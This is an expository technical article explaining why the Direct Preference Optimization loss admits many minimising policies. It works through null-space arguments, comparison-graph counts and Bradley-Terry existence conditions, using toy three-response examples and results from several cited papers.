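# Why the DPO loss does not determine a unique policy

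## What does DPO train, and what would it take for its loss to fix one policy?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function, a number that training reduces. The loss depends only on how the two responses in each pair compare with each other, so two models can have the same loss even if they treat all other responses very differently.

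In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Finding the right data and settings for DPO took until about that autumn, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, which gives a probability distribution over all possible responses for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and the probabilities of all responses to a given prompt, whatever their length, have to add up to one.

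Before preference training, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good responses and train the model to predict them token by token. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says this stage teaches formatting and forms the base of instruction-following. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which is the baseline for measuring how later training changes the model.

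To collect preference data, developers then sample two responses to the same prompt, typically from the fine-tuned model, and a labeller picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response y_w and the dispreferred response y_l form a preference pair.

To learn from such choices one needs a model of how labellers make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a numerical reward r(x,y) and sets

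P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one leads by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The model also simplifies human preferences. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that it excludes intransitive preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

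### The RLHF objective

RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption. It then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

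The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is zero when the two policies agree, positive when they differ, and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref rules out. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the distribution it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

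To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Let A have reward log 2 ≈ 0.693, let B and C have reward 0, and set β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.277 |
| Optimum | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.396 | 0.060 | 0.336 |
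| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.916 | −0.223 |

Always answering A earns the most reward and still does worse than not training at all, because the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The optimum in the middle row comes from a formula:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Each optimal probability is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward, divided by the total of these products, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Here the factors are 2, 1 and 1, the products are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and Z is 1.4. The optimal probabilities are therefore 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

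To see that this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_r and negative for every other policy. So once the reward function, β and the reference policy are fixed, the RLHF objective has exactly one optimum.

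### Deriving the DPO loss

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem by inverting the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

Write h(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far a policy has raised or lowered it relative to the reference. For the optimal policy the inverted formula then reads r(x,y) = β h(y) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

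r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β h(y_w) − β h(y_l).

The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The probability of the observed choice is then σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l)), which contains no reward model and no intractable sum.

So far π is the unknown optimal policy. The last step puts the trainable model in its place and adjusts that model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the preference pairs gives the DPO loss:

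L(π) = − average of log σ( β h(y_w) − β h(y_l) ).

The quantity β h(y) is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin.

Suppose training has moved the policy in the three-response example to 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C, and the data contain one pair, in which the labeller preferred A to B. The log-ratio of A is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and that of B is log(0.2/0.4) = −0.693. With β = 1, the margin is 1.099, the model's probability for the recorded choice is σ(1.099) = 0.75, and the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.288. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2 = 0.693, as in every DPO run that starts from its reference policy. Neither calculation uses the probability of C.

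The loss also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the same policy has a margin of 0.110 and a loss of 0.640, so loss values from runs with different β are not comparable. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiments.

### Population loss, empirical loss and their minimisers

People often switch between two versions of this loss when they argue about DPO. Training uses the empirical loss, which is an average over a finite dataset. Theory often uses the population loss, which is the average over the process that generates pairs and labels. The idealised version of the population loss assumes that every pair of responses appears and that labellers judge each pair infinitely often.

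The two can pull a policy to different places. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with the rewards above, labellers prefer A to B two times in three, since σ(log 2) = 2/3. For a margin m between A and B, this pair then contributes

−(2/3) log σ(m) − (1/3) log σ(−m)

to the population loss. The lowest value, about 0.637, lies at m = log 2, which is exactly the true difference in reward. The policy with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 has overshot, and scores 0.654. On a dataset with the single label "A over B", however, overshooting carries no cost. The empirical loss is −log σ(m), which goes on falling towards zero as the margin grows and never gets there.

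A minimiser is a policy that attains the lowest possible loss or, where no policy attains it, as with the single label, a limit of policies whose loss approaches it. Non-identifiability means that at least two different policies are minimisers for the same data and loss. It comes from the data and the loss themselves, so a better optimiser cannot remove it.

### Why the link to RLHF seems to imply a unique policy

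RLHF has one optimum for each reward function, and DPO is derived from the same objective by algebra, which suggests that DPO has one optimum too. A theorem by Rafailov and colleagues appears to confirm this. They treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Each class of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), because the probabilities under π must add up to one. They conclude that their change of variables "allows for the exact recovery of the optimal policy".

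*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) later repeated the point in stronger terms. It states that the reward function that best fits the data and the DPO policy correspond one-to-one, and shows that this policy is the RLHF policy when β equals the weight of the RLHF penalty.

The algebra correctly shows that a class of reward functions determines a policy, but it does not show that the data determine the class. In the toy case, suppose labellers provide unlimited comparisons among all three responses. The comparisons of A with B then require π(A)/π(B) = 2. The comparisons of A with C require π(A)/π(C) = 4, because the reference already favours A over C by two to one and the reward doubles that. Since probabilities add up to one, the only policy with these ratios assigns 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to A, B and C, which is the RLHF optimum. If no labeller ever sees C, the data do not fix the second ratio,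 so the loss does not determine the probability of C.

So the equivalence assumes that the comparisons cover all responses. Rafailov and colleagues recognized part of this, noting that preference models of this family are under-specified and that estimating rewards usually requires extra constraints. DPO requires probabilities to add up to one, which determines the constant that can be added to all the rewards for a prompt, but not the reward of a response that labellers never compared with anything.

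Several papers have since described what the DPO loss still determines when coverage fails. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that the DPO solution equals the optimal policy only up to a constant factor on the responses the data cover, which leaves their total probability undetermined. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF agree only if the RLHF optimum respects the recorded preferences. Even then, its proof shows agreement only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities within each pair, which is much weaker than agreement on the policy.

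Song and colleagues call the equivalence "folklore". In their analysis, it requires the implicit reward to be right for every response, whereas supervised learning can at best achieve a small average error on responses like those in the data. They show why this difference matters with an example of three responses, the third of which has probability zero under the reference policy. Lowering the implicit rewards of the first two by the same small amount δ from their values at the RLHF optimum multiplies both probabilities by exp(−δ/β) and moves the lost probability to the third response. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a response that the RLHF optimum never produces gets 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, although the average error on the data is tiny.

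Song and colleagues also prove a positive result. If no allowed policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most order C times the square root of the average squared error in the implicit reward. This condition, which they call global coverage, is very demanding for language models. Among 10^470 responses, the least likely has a reference probability of at most 10^−470, so if the policy can be any distribution, C is at least 10^470 and the bound is vacuous. A restricted class of policies could have a smaller C, but whether it is small enough to be useful would have to be checked.

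Restricting the policy class creates a separate problem from non-identifiability, because the loss may have a single minimiser that is the wrong policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines a parametric policy choosing among three responses, using the population loss so that a shortage of labels is not the issue. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO could move this policy in the desired direction, in the opposite direction, or perhaps not at all. Global coverage is therefore not sufficient for reaching the optimum when the model cannot represent every distribution.

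Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that real preference datasets cover only a minuscule part of the possible prompts and responses, and that the loss can then have several global minima. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the original DPO experiments used, contains about 170,000 dialogues. Each dialogue ends with one pair of responses, so for a typical prompt, labellers have compared only two of the possible responses.

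## Why do many policies reach the same DPO loss?

The DPO loss does not determine the probability of a response that labellers never compared with any other, as the example with A, B and C showed. Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to prove the general case in their 2024 paper on overoptimization.

### Writing the loss with a matrix

Take one prompt with N possible responses (N is finite if responses have a maximum length) and list their log-ratios in a vector h. For each preference pair, write a vector q, also with N entries, that has +1 in the position of the preferred response, −1 in the position of the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying q and h entry by entry and adding up the products gives h(y_w) − h(y_l), so the margin of the pair is β q·h. With n pairs, the loss is

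L(h) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(β q_i·h).

The vectors q_i form the rows of a matrix Q. The product Qh lists all n differences, and the loss depends on the policy only through this list. With many prompts, Q has one column for every combination of a prompt and a response, but still only one row per preference pair.

The null space of Q is the set of vectors u for which Qu = 0. For any such u, Q(h + u) = Qh, so adding u to the log-ratios leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The dimension of the null space is at least the number of columns minus the number of rows, which is very large because there are far more possible responses (columns) than preference pairs (rows).

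In the three-response example from the previous section, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, training has moved them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the data contain the single label "A over B". Q is then the single row (1, −1, 0), and the vector u = (−1, −1, 0) lies in its null space. Adding u to the log-ratios divides the probabilities of A and B by e, which gives 0.221 and 0.074. The three probabilities no longer add up to one, but C's can be raised to make up the difference without changing the loss, because C's entry in Q is zero. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.706 gives a valid policy in which A is still three times as likely as B. With β = 1, the loss is 0.288, the same as before, but the most likely response is now C instead of A.

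### Proposition 1

Rafailov and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. Let S be the set of prompt-response combinations that appear in the data. The proposition has two conditions:

- The null space of Q contains a nonzero vector that changes only the log-ratios of responses in S.
- Every prompt has at least one response that does not appear in the data.

Under these conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that place weight on unseen responses.

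The proof follows the same steps as the example. It starts from a minimiser and picks a null-space vector u that is nonzero only at seen responses and has at least one negative entry. Adding u keeps the loss the same and lowers the probability of at least one seen response. The probabilities may no longer add up to one, so the proof adds a vector v, which is nonzero only at unseen responses and brings the total back to one. In the example, v is (0, 0, 1.261), because 0.706 is e^1.261 times 0.2.

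The published proof has a small gap here. A vector with one negative entry can also have large positive entries, which can push the total probability of the seen responses above one. No choice of v can then bring the total back to one, since a probability cannot be negative. Setting u to −t at every seen response to the prompt, for some t > 0, closes the gap. Each row of Q contains one +1 and one −1, so the constant cancels and u is in the null space. The probability of each seen response is multiplied by e^(−t), and the probability removed is added to an unseen response. Every value of t gives a different policy, so infinitely many policies reach the same loss.

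The result goes back to *Contrastive Preference Learning* by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023). Their method learns from preferences between short segments of behaviour, such as a robot arm's movements, and uses log-probabilities where DPO uses log-ratios. They show that DPO's preference model is the special case in which the task ends after a single step. They treat the loss as a logistic regression and compute its matrix of second derivatives, which in our notation is proportional to QᵀDQ, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The curvature is therefore never negative, so the loss is convex in the log-probabilities. But the curvature is zero in every direction in the null space of Q, so the loss is not strictly convex.

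A loss that is convex in this sense has no local minimum worse than the global one, but it can have a region of equally good minimisers. The DPO loss is convex in the log-probabilities, but generally not in a neural network's parameters.

### One label in each direction

To illustrate the proposition, Rafailov and colleagues use a prompt with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and two conflicting labels. One labeller preferred y₁ to y₂, another preferred y₂ to y₁, and nobody judged y₃. If m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the average loss is

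−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

The loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals log 2, or 0.693. A margin of zero means the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of y₁ to y₂. If the reference makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely, as is implicit in the example, the minimisers are all policies of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a) with 0 < a ≤ ½. If the reference made y₁ three times as likely as y₂, the minimisers would be (3a, a, 1 − 4a).

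With the reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, some of these policies look like this:

| a | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.832 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.693 | 1.592 |

All four rows have the same DPO loss, but the RLHF objective would differ between them. If a reward model gave all three responses the same reward, the objective would be a constant minus β times the last column, and only the reference policy would maximise it.

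Rafailov and colleagues list (0, 0, 1) among the minimisers, but strictly it is a limit of minimisers. At that point the margin is undefined, because it is a difference between two logarithms of zero. The loss stays at 0.693 however small a becomes, as long as a is above zero. This makes no practical difference, because a policy with a equal to one in a billion is a minimiser and would almost never produce either of the responses labellers saw.

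Hejna and colleagues give a version with arbitrary label counts. If c₁ labels favour y₁ and c₂ favour y₂, the loss is lowest when the margin equals log(c₁/c₂). For DPO with β = 1 and a reference that gives the two responses equal probability, y₁ must then be c₁/c₂ times as likely as y₂. With twice as many labels for y₁, the minimisers are the policies (2a, a, 1 − 3a). Both the RLHF optimum of the earlier example, (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) have this form. More labels on the same two responses would improve the estimate of the ratio but give no information about a.

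### Do labellers have to disagree?

Rafailov and colleagues describe the null-space condition as the harder one to satisfy and say that conflicting preferences are one way to satisfy it. Read literally, this would make the proposition nearly irrelevant to real datasets, because a typical prompt has only one pair with one label, so its preferences cannot conflict.

The condition holds for every dataset that contains at least one pair. The vector that equals 1 at both responses of a pair and 0 elsewhere changes only the log-ratios of seen responses, and it leaves the difference between the pair's log-ratios unchanged. A group is a set of responses that comparisons connect, directly or through other responses. More generally, adding the same constant to every log-ratio in a group always gives a vector in the null space.

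Conflicting labels cannot enlarge the null space, because adding rows to a matrix can only shrink its null space or leave it unchanged. In the three-response example, the label "y₁ over y₂" contributes the row (1, −1, 0) and the opposite label contributes (−1, 1, 0). The second row is −1 times the first, so deleting it leaves the null space unchanged. The constant vector is also in the null space in the setting of Hejna and colleagues when the two segments in each comparison have the same length, as in their robotics experiments.

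The proof of Proposition 1 starts from a policy that attains the lowest loss, and the conflicting labels ensure that one exists. With the single label "y₁ over y₂", no policy attains it. Hejna and colleagues note that without opposing labels the solution moves to the limit (1, 0, 0), where some of the implied rewards are infinite. The opposing label prevents this by keeping the best margin finite.

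For any fixed margin, such as 5, all policies in which y₁ leads y₂ by that margin have the same loss, whether the two responses together get 99% of the probability or 1%. As the margin grows, the loss approaches zero in both cases. The limiting policies are therefore all those of the form (a, 0, 1 − a) with a greater than 0, of which (1, 0, 0) is only one.

Other loss functions also fail to determine a unique policy. Proposition 1 covers any method that applies a convex function to the margin, including Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which in the version Rafailov and colleagues use replaces −log σ(m) with (m − 1)². With IPO, a single label is enough to give a finite best margin, which is 1, so no conflicting labels are needed. If β = 1 and the reference makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely, y₁ must be e times as likely as y₂, and the minimisers are (ea, a, 1 − (1 + e)a), where a is still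 free. SLiC-HF, which Rafailov and colleagues also compare, uses a hinge loss that is zero for every margin of at least 1, so even the ratio between the two seen responses is not unique.

### How many dimensions stay free?

The DPO loss has infinitely many minimisers (Proposition 1), and the comparison graph shows how large this family is. For one prompt, the graph has a point for every possible response and an edge between any two responses that labellers compared. The groups are the connected components of this graph, and an unseen response forms a group of one.

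A vector u lies in the null space exactly when u(y_w) = u(y_l) for every pair. This means u has the same value at both ends of each edge, and therefore throughout each group. Its value in each group can be chosen independently, so with c groups the null space has c dimensions. Probabilities must add up to one, which removes one dimension and leaves c − 1.

One can also see this without matrices. Write the probability of a response as the total probability of its group, which I will call its mass, times the response's share within the group:

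π(y|x) = mass(group of y) × share(y).

Both responses in a preference pair belong to the same group, so the group's mass cancels in the ratio of their probabilities and only their shares remain. The loss can therefore fix the proportions within a group, but not the mass of each group. The c masses add up to one, which again leaves c − 1 free numbers.

For a prompt with N possible responses the count works out as follows:

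| Comparisons for the prompt | Groups | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | N | N − 1 |
| One pair | N − 1 | N − 2 |
| Two pairs with no response in common | N − 2 | N − 3 |
| Four responses, all compared with each other | N − 3 | N − 4 |
| Enough to connect all responses | 1 | 0 |

For each prompt, a policy over N responses has N − 1 dimensions, and the loss constrains none of them if the prompt has no data. One pair constrains one dimension. Comparing four responses with each other takes six pairs but constrains only three dimensions, because the probability ratios of A to B and of B to C determine the ratio of A to C. The loss constrains all N − 1 dimensions only if the comparisons connect all N responses, which takes at least N − 1 pairs.

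The count also shows that the loss can fail to determine a unique policy even when every response appears in the data. Suppose a prompt has exactly four possible responses, and labellers compared A with B and C with D. Proposition 1 does not apply, because its conclusion is about unseen responses and there are none here. But the responses still form two groups, A and B in one and C and D in the other, and the loss does not determine how to split the probability between them.

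The uniqueness argument in the original DPO paper has a gap. Data with c groups leave c constants in the rewards undetermined, one per group, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one can fix only one of them. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from statistics. The Bradley-Terry model does not always have a unique maximum likelihood estimate, so the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which has the linear relation to the true reward that the RLHF optimum requires.

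### The scale for a language model

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens, the length of a short sentence. The TL;DR dataset of Reddit post summaries, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their main experiments, has roughly 92,000 preference pairs. For each pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so a pair can remove at most one free dimension. Even if all 92,000 pairs belonged to one prompt and none were redundant, about 10^94 dimensions would remain free.

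Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^80 were a sensible answer, there would still be about 10^14 sensible answers. The total probability of the gibberish also matters, even if how the model divides it among individual sequences does not, because it determines how often the model produces gibberish.

Collecting more responses per prompt barely reduces the number of unconstrained dimensions. The UltraFeedback dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and the binarised version that developers often use for DPO keeps two. The binarised data constrain at most one dimension per prompt, or 64,000 in total. Comparing all four responses would raise the limit to 192,000.

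The count assumes that a policy can be any distribution over responses. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and changing its parameters to raise the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. This weakens the argument, but probably not enough to make the policy unique. The Pythia models in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues have between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, while 92,000 pairs supply only 92,000 margins. Even in the smallest model, holding those margins fixed would normally leave about a billion directions in which the parameters can move. Some of those directions do not change the policy, so this suggests that many policies remain but does not prove it.

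### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, a paper whose first version called the method C-3DPO, arrive at the same problem by treating DPO as classification. For each pair, the policy implies a probability that y_w is the better response:

p_w = ρ_w^β / (ρ_w^β + ρ_l^β), where ρ_w = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) and ρ_l = π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x).

This is the same number as σ of the margin. Training compares it with a label. In ordinary DPO the label is 1, and the margin that would match it is infinite. The equation is easier to read with a soft label 1 − ε, which a variant of DPO uses to allow for labelling errors. The loss for the pair is then lowest when p_w = 1 − ε, or equivalently when

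π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) × ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β).

The left-hand side contains two unknown probabilities and the right-hand side is a known number, so we have one equation with two unknowns. Asadi and colleagues therefore call the problem underspecified. Suppose the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, β = 1 and ε = 1/21. The preferred response must then be 20 times as likely as the other. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. A policy with the first pair of probabilities gives one of the two responses 42% of the time, compared with 0.42% for a policy with the second pair.

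This agrees with the count by groups. One equation for two unknowns leaves one free dimension, the total probability of the pair. The other N − 2 responses share the remaining probability, and their shares can vary in N − 3 dimensions. The total is N − 2 dimensions, as in the table. Asadi and colleagues propose a second equation for the pair as a remedy. It would determine the pair's two probabilities, but not how the other responses share the rest.

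They also show that one can derive the DPO loss from an objective other than that of RLHF. Their alternative maximises expected reward with a penalty that sums π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses in the data only, so it does not penalise changes to unseen responses. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every seen response that the data contain,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λ)/β − 1),

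where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the log-ratios of two seen responses removes both λ and the −1, and leaves β h(y_w) − β h(y_l) = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). This is the relation from which the original derivation obtained the DPO loss.

In the running example, where the data compare only A with B, the two objectives have different optima. The RLHF optimum is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143), and the alternative objective's is (0.294, 0.147, 0.559). The second makes C the most likely response, although C has a lower reward than A. Both optima make A twice as likely as B and minimise the population DPO loss for that comparison.

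Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with several values of β and used 32 sampled responses per test prompt to estimate each model's KL divergence from the reference policy. Larger values of β kept the model closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that the DPO loss does little to push probability toward responses very different from those in the data, and they do not conclude that DPO needs an explicit penalty on unseen responses. Their results are evidence about the policies that training reached when it started from the reference, but policies much farther away would have had the same loss.

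## When does the DPO loss have exactly one minimiser?

The DPO loss determines the policy for a prompt only if some policy attains the lowest possible loss (existence) and no other policy does (uniqueness). Either condition can hold without the other, as the table shows for a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. In the table, "A > B" stands for one label marking A as preferred to B.

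| Labels | Does a policy attain the lowest loss? | Minimisers |
|---|---|---|
| A > B | No | Every (a, 0, 1 − a) |
| A > B, B > A | Yes | Every policy with the reference ratio of A to B |
| A > B, B > C, A > C | No | Only (1, 0, 0) |
| A > B, B > C, C > A | Yes | Only the reference policy |

With the three labels A > B, B > C and A > C, the loss approaches zero only if the margins of A over B and of B over C both grow without bound. No policy reaches zero loss, but every sequence of policies whose loss approaches zero converges to the same limit, the policy that always answers A. With the cycle in the last row, the three margins add up to zero, so raising one lowers another. The loss is lowest, at log 2, when all three margins are zero, and the policy then equals the reference.

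### When does a finite minimum exist?

For a single prompt, the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with implicit rewards in place of rewards. Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimiser, unique up to a constant added to all rewards, exactly when the graph of preferences is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from one response to another if a labeller preferred the first to the second at least once, and it is strongly connected if one can follow the arrows from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that any linear constraint on the rewards fixes the constant, as long as its coefficients do not add up to zero. In DPO, the requirement that probabilities add up to one fixes it.

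To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the responses in some set never lost to any response outside it but beat at least one. Raising all their rewards by the same amount leaves comparisons within the set unchanged and makes their wins over outside responses more probable, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the rewards rise. If the graph is strongly connected, every set that leaves out at least one response contains a response that lost to one outside it. Raising the set's rewards far enough makes that result so improbable that the DPO loss goes up again.

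When the comparisons split the responses into several groups, the same argument applies to each group separately. A finite minimum exists if, within each group, a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. The loss still does not determine how the policy divides probability between the groups.

A connected comparison graph therefore does not guarantee that a minimiser exists, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses. The labels A > B, B > C and A > C connect all three responses, but no chain of wins leads back to A. The paper also notes that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the labels. Before then, one can use the comparison graph and the true rewards to bound the chance that it fails. An earlier result of this kind assumes that labellers compare every pair, and requires many comparisons and rewards that are not too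 far apart.

A typical DPO dataset has one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so the dispreferred response never wins a comparison and the dataset never meets the condition for a unique minimiser. Adding more labels per pair helps only slowly. If 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, five independent labellers all agree 33% of the time, and ten all agree 11% of the time. Whenever they all agree, the loss has no finite minimiser.

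Now suppose four labellers compare y₁ with y₂ and three of them choose y₁. The margin that minimises the loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the label counts, which is log 3, or about 1.099, and the loss at that margin is 0.562. Since the margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, π(y₁)/π(y₂) must be 3^(1/β) times its reference value. This factor is 3 when β = 1 and 3^10, or 59,049, when β = 0.1. If β = 0.1 and the reference makes the two responses equally likely, y₂ has a probability of at most 0.0017%.

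So a finite minimum can still be far from the reference policy, and it is not unique if the prompt has other possible responses.

### The minimisers when no finite minimum exists

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains that when Ford's condition fails, some estimated win probabilities equal 0 or 1. In DPO, a win probability of 1 for y_w over y_l requires the ratio of their policy probabilities to be infinite.

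Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out what this means for the whole policy. They leave out the prompt and assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Each pair has a single label. Their Proposition 1 states that under these assumptions the ratio

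π(y_w) π_ref(y_l) / ( π(y_l) π_ref(y_w) )

tends to infinity for every pair and every global minimiser, whatever the value of β. Their Corollary 1 adds the assumption that the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimiser if and only if

- the total probability of all responses that never appear as dispreferred tends to 1, and
- every preferred response has a probability above zero.

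Responses that never appear as dispreferred include all the unseen ones. Suppose the labels are A > B and C > D, and nobody judged E. One minimiser gives A and C 50% each. Another gives A and C 0.1% each and E the remaining 99.8%. Fisch and colleagues conclude that some global minimisers put nearly all probability on responses outside the training set and almost none on the preferred ones. They note that one can see this as classic overfitting, with the added problem that the model may almost never produce anything like the good responses in its training data.

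The second condition of the corollary has to hold for the limiting policy, not only for the policies that approach it. If π(y_w) and π(y_l) shrink towards zero at the same rate, π(y_w) is positive at every step and the total probability of the responses that are never dispreferred tends to 1, but the margin does not grow and the loss does not fall. If π(y_w) instead shrinks like ε and π(y_l) like ε², their ratio goes to infinity and the loss goes to zero, although the preferred response has zero probability in the limit. When no policy attains the lowest loss, limits have to be counted as minimisers, so a minimiser can give the preferred responses a probability of exactly zero.

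We can drop the assumption of disjoint pairs by sorting the responses into clusters, where two responses share a cluster if a chain of wins leads from each to the other. Ford's theorem gives finite, unique proportions within each cluster. Between clusters, wins run in only one direction, so the loss approaches its lowest value only as the winning cluster becomes infinitely more likely than the losing one. In the limit, all probability lies on clusters that never lost to a response outside the cluster, and it can be split among them in any way. The limiting policy is therefore unique exactly when there is only one such cluster.

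An unseen response has never lost a comparison, so it always forms an unbeaten cluster of its own. This is why the policies of Fisch and colleagues can put their probability on unseen responses. The minimiser can also fail to be unique when every response has been seen. If A, B and C are the only possible responses and the labels are A > C and B > C, the comparison graph is connected, but A and B are both unbeaten, and every policy (a, 1 − a, 0) is a minimiser. Counting the groups of the comparison graph gives zero free dimensions here, because only one policy fits any fixed list of margins. But both margins go to infinity, and the loss does not determine how fast one grows relative to the other.

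Fisch and colleagues say their assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and the policies have billions of parameters. The assumption of disjoint pairs is mild when every prompt has one pair. Assuming a separate parameter for each response is less realistic, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses. The corollary therefore establishes which policies reach the lowest loss, but not which of them training produces.

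### Why the KL penalty does not prevent this

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when labels are unanimous, the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO does not keep the policy close to the reference, however large β is. If y₁ always beats y₂, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy's ratio of the probability of y₁ to that of y₂ is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). This factor is infinite for every β, so the probability of y₂ is zero.

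They add that the problem is worse with finite data. Even if people prefer y₁ only 80% of the time, a handful of labels can easily be unanimous, and the optimal policy for those labels gives y₂ zero probability.

To test this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy with three possible responses on the labels A > B, B > C and A > C. They ran 18,000 steps of the Adam optimiser and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. For every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always answers A. This is expected from the win graph, in which A is the only unbeaten response.

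The paper's next example is meant to show that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. The dataset as printed cannot show this, because it contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A, with no comparisons involving C. The claim does follow from Ford's condition if the response has lost at least once.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

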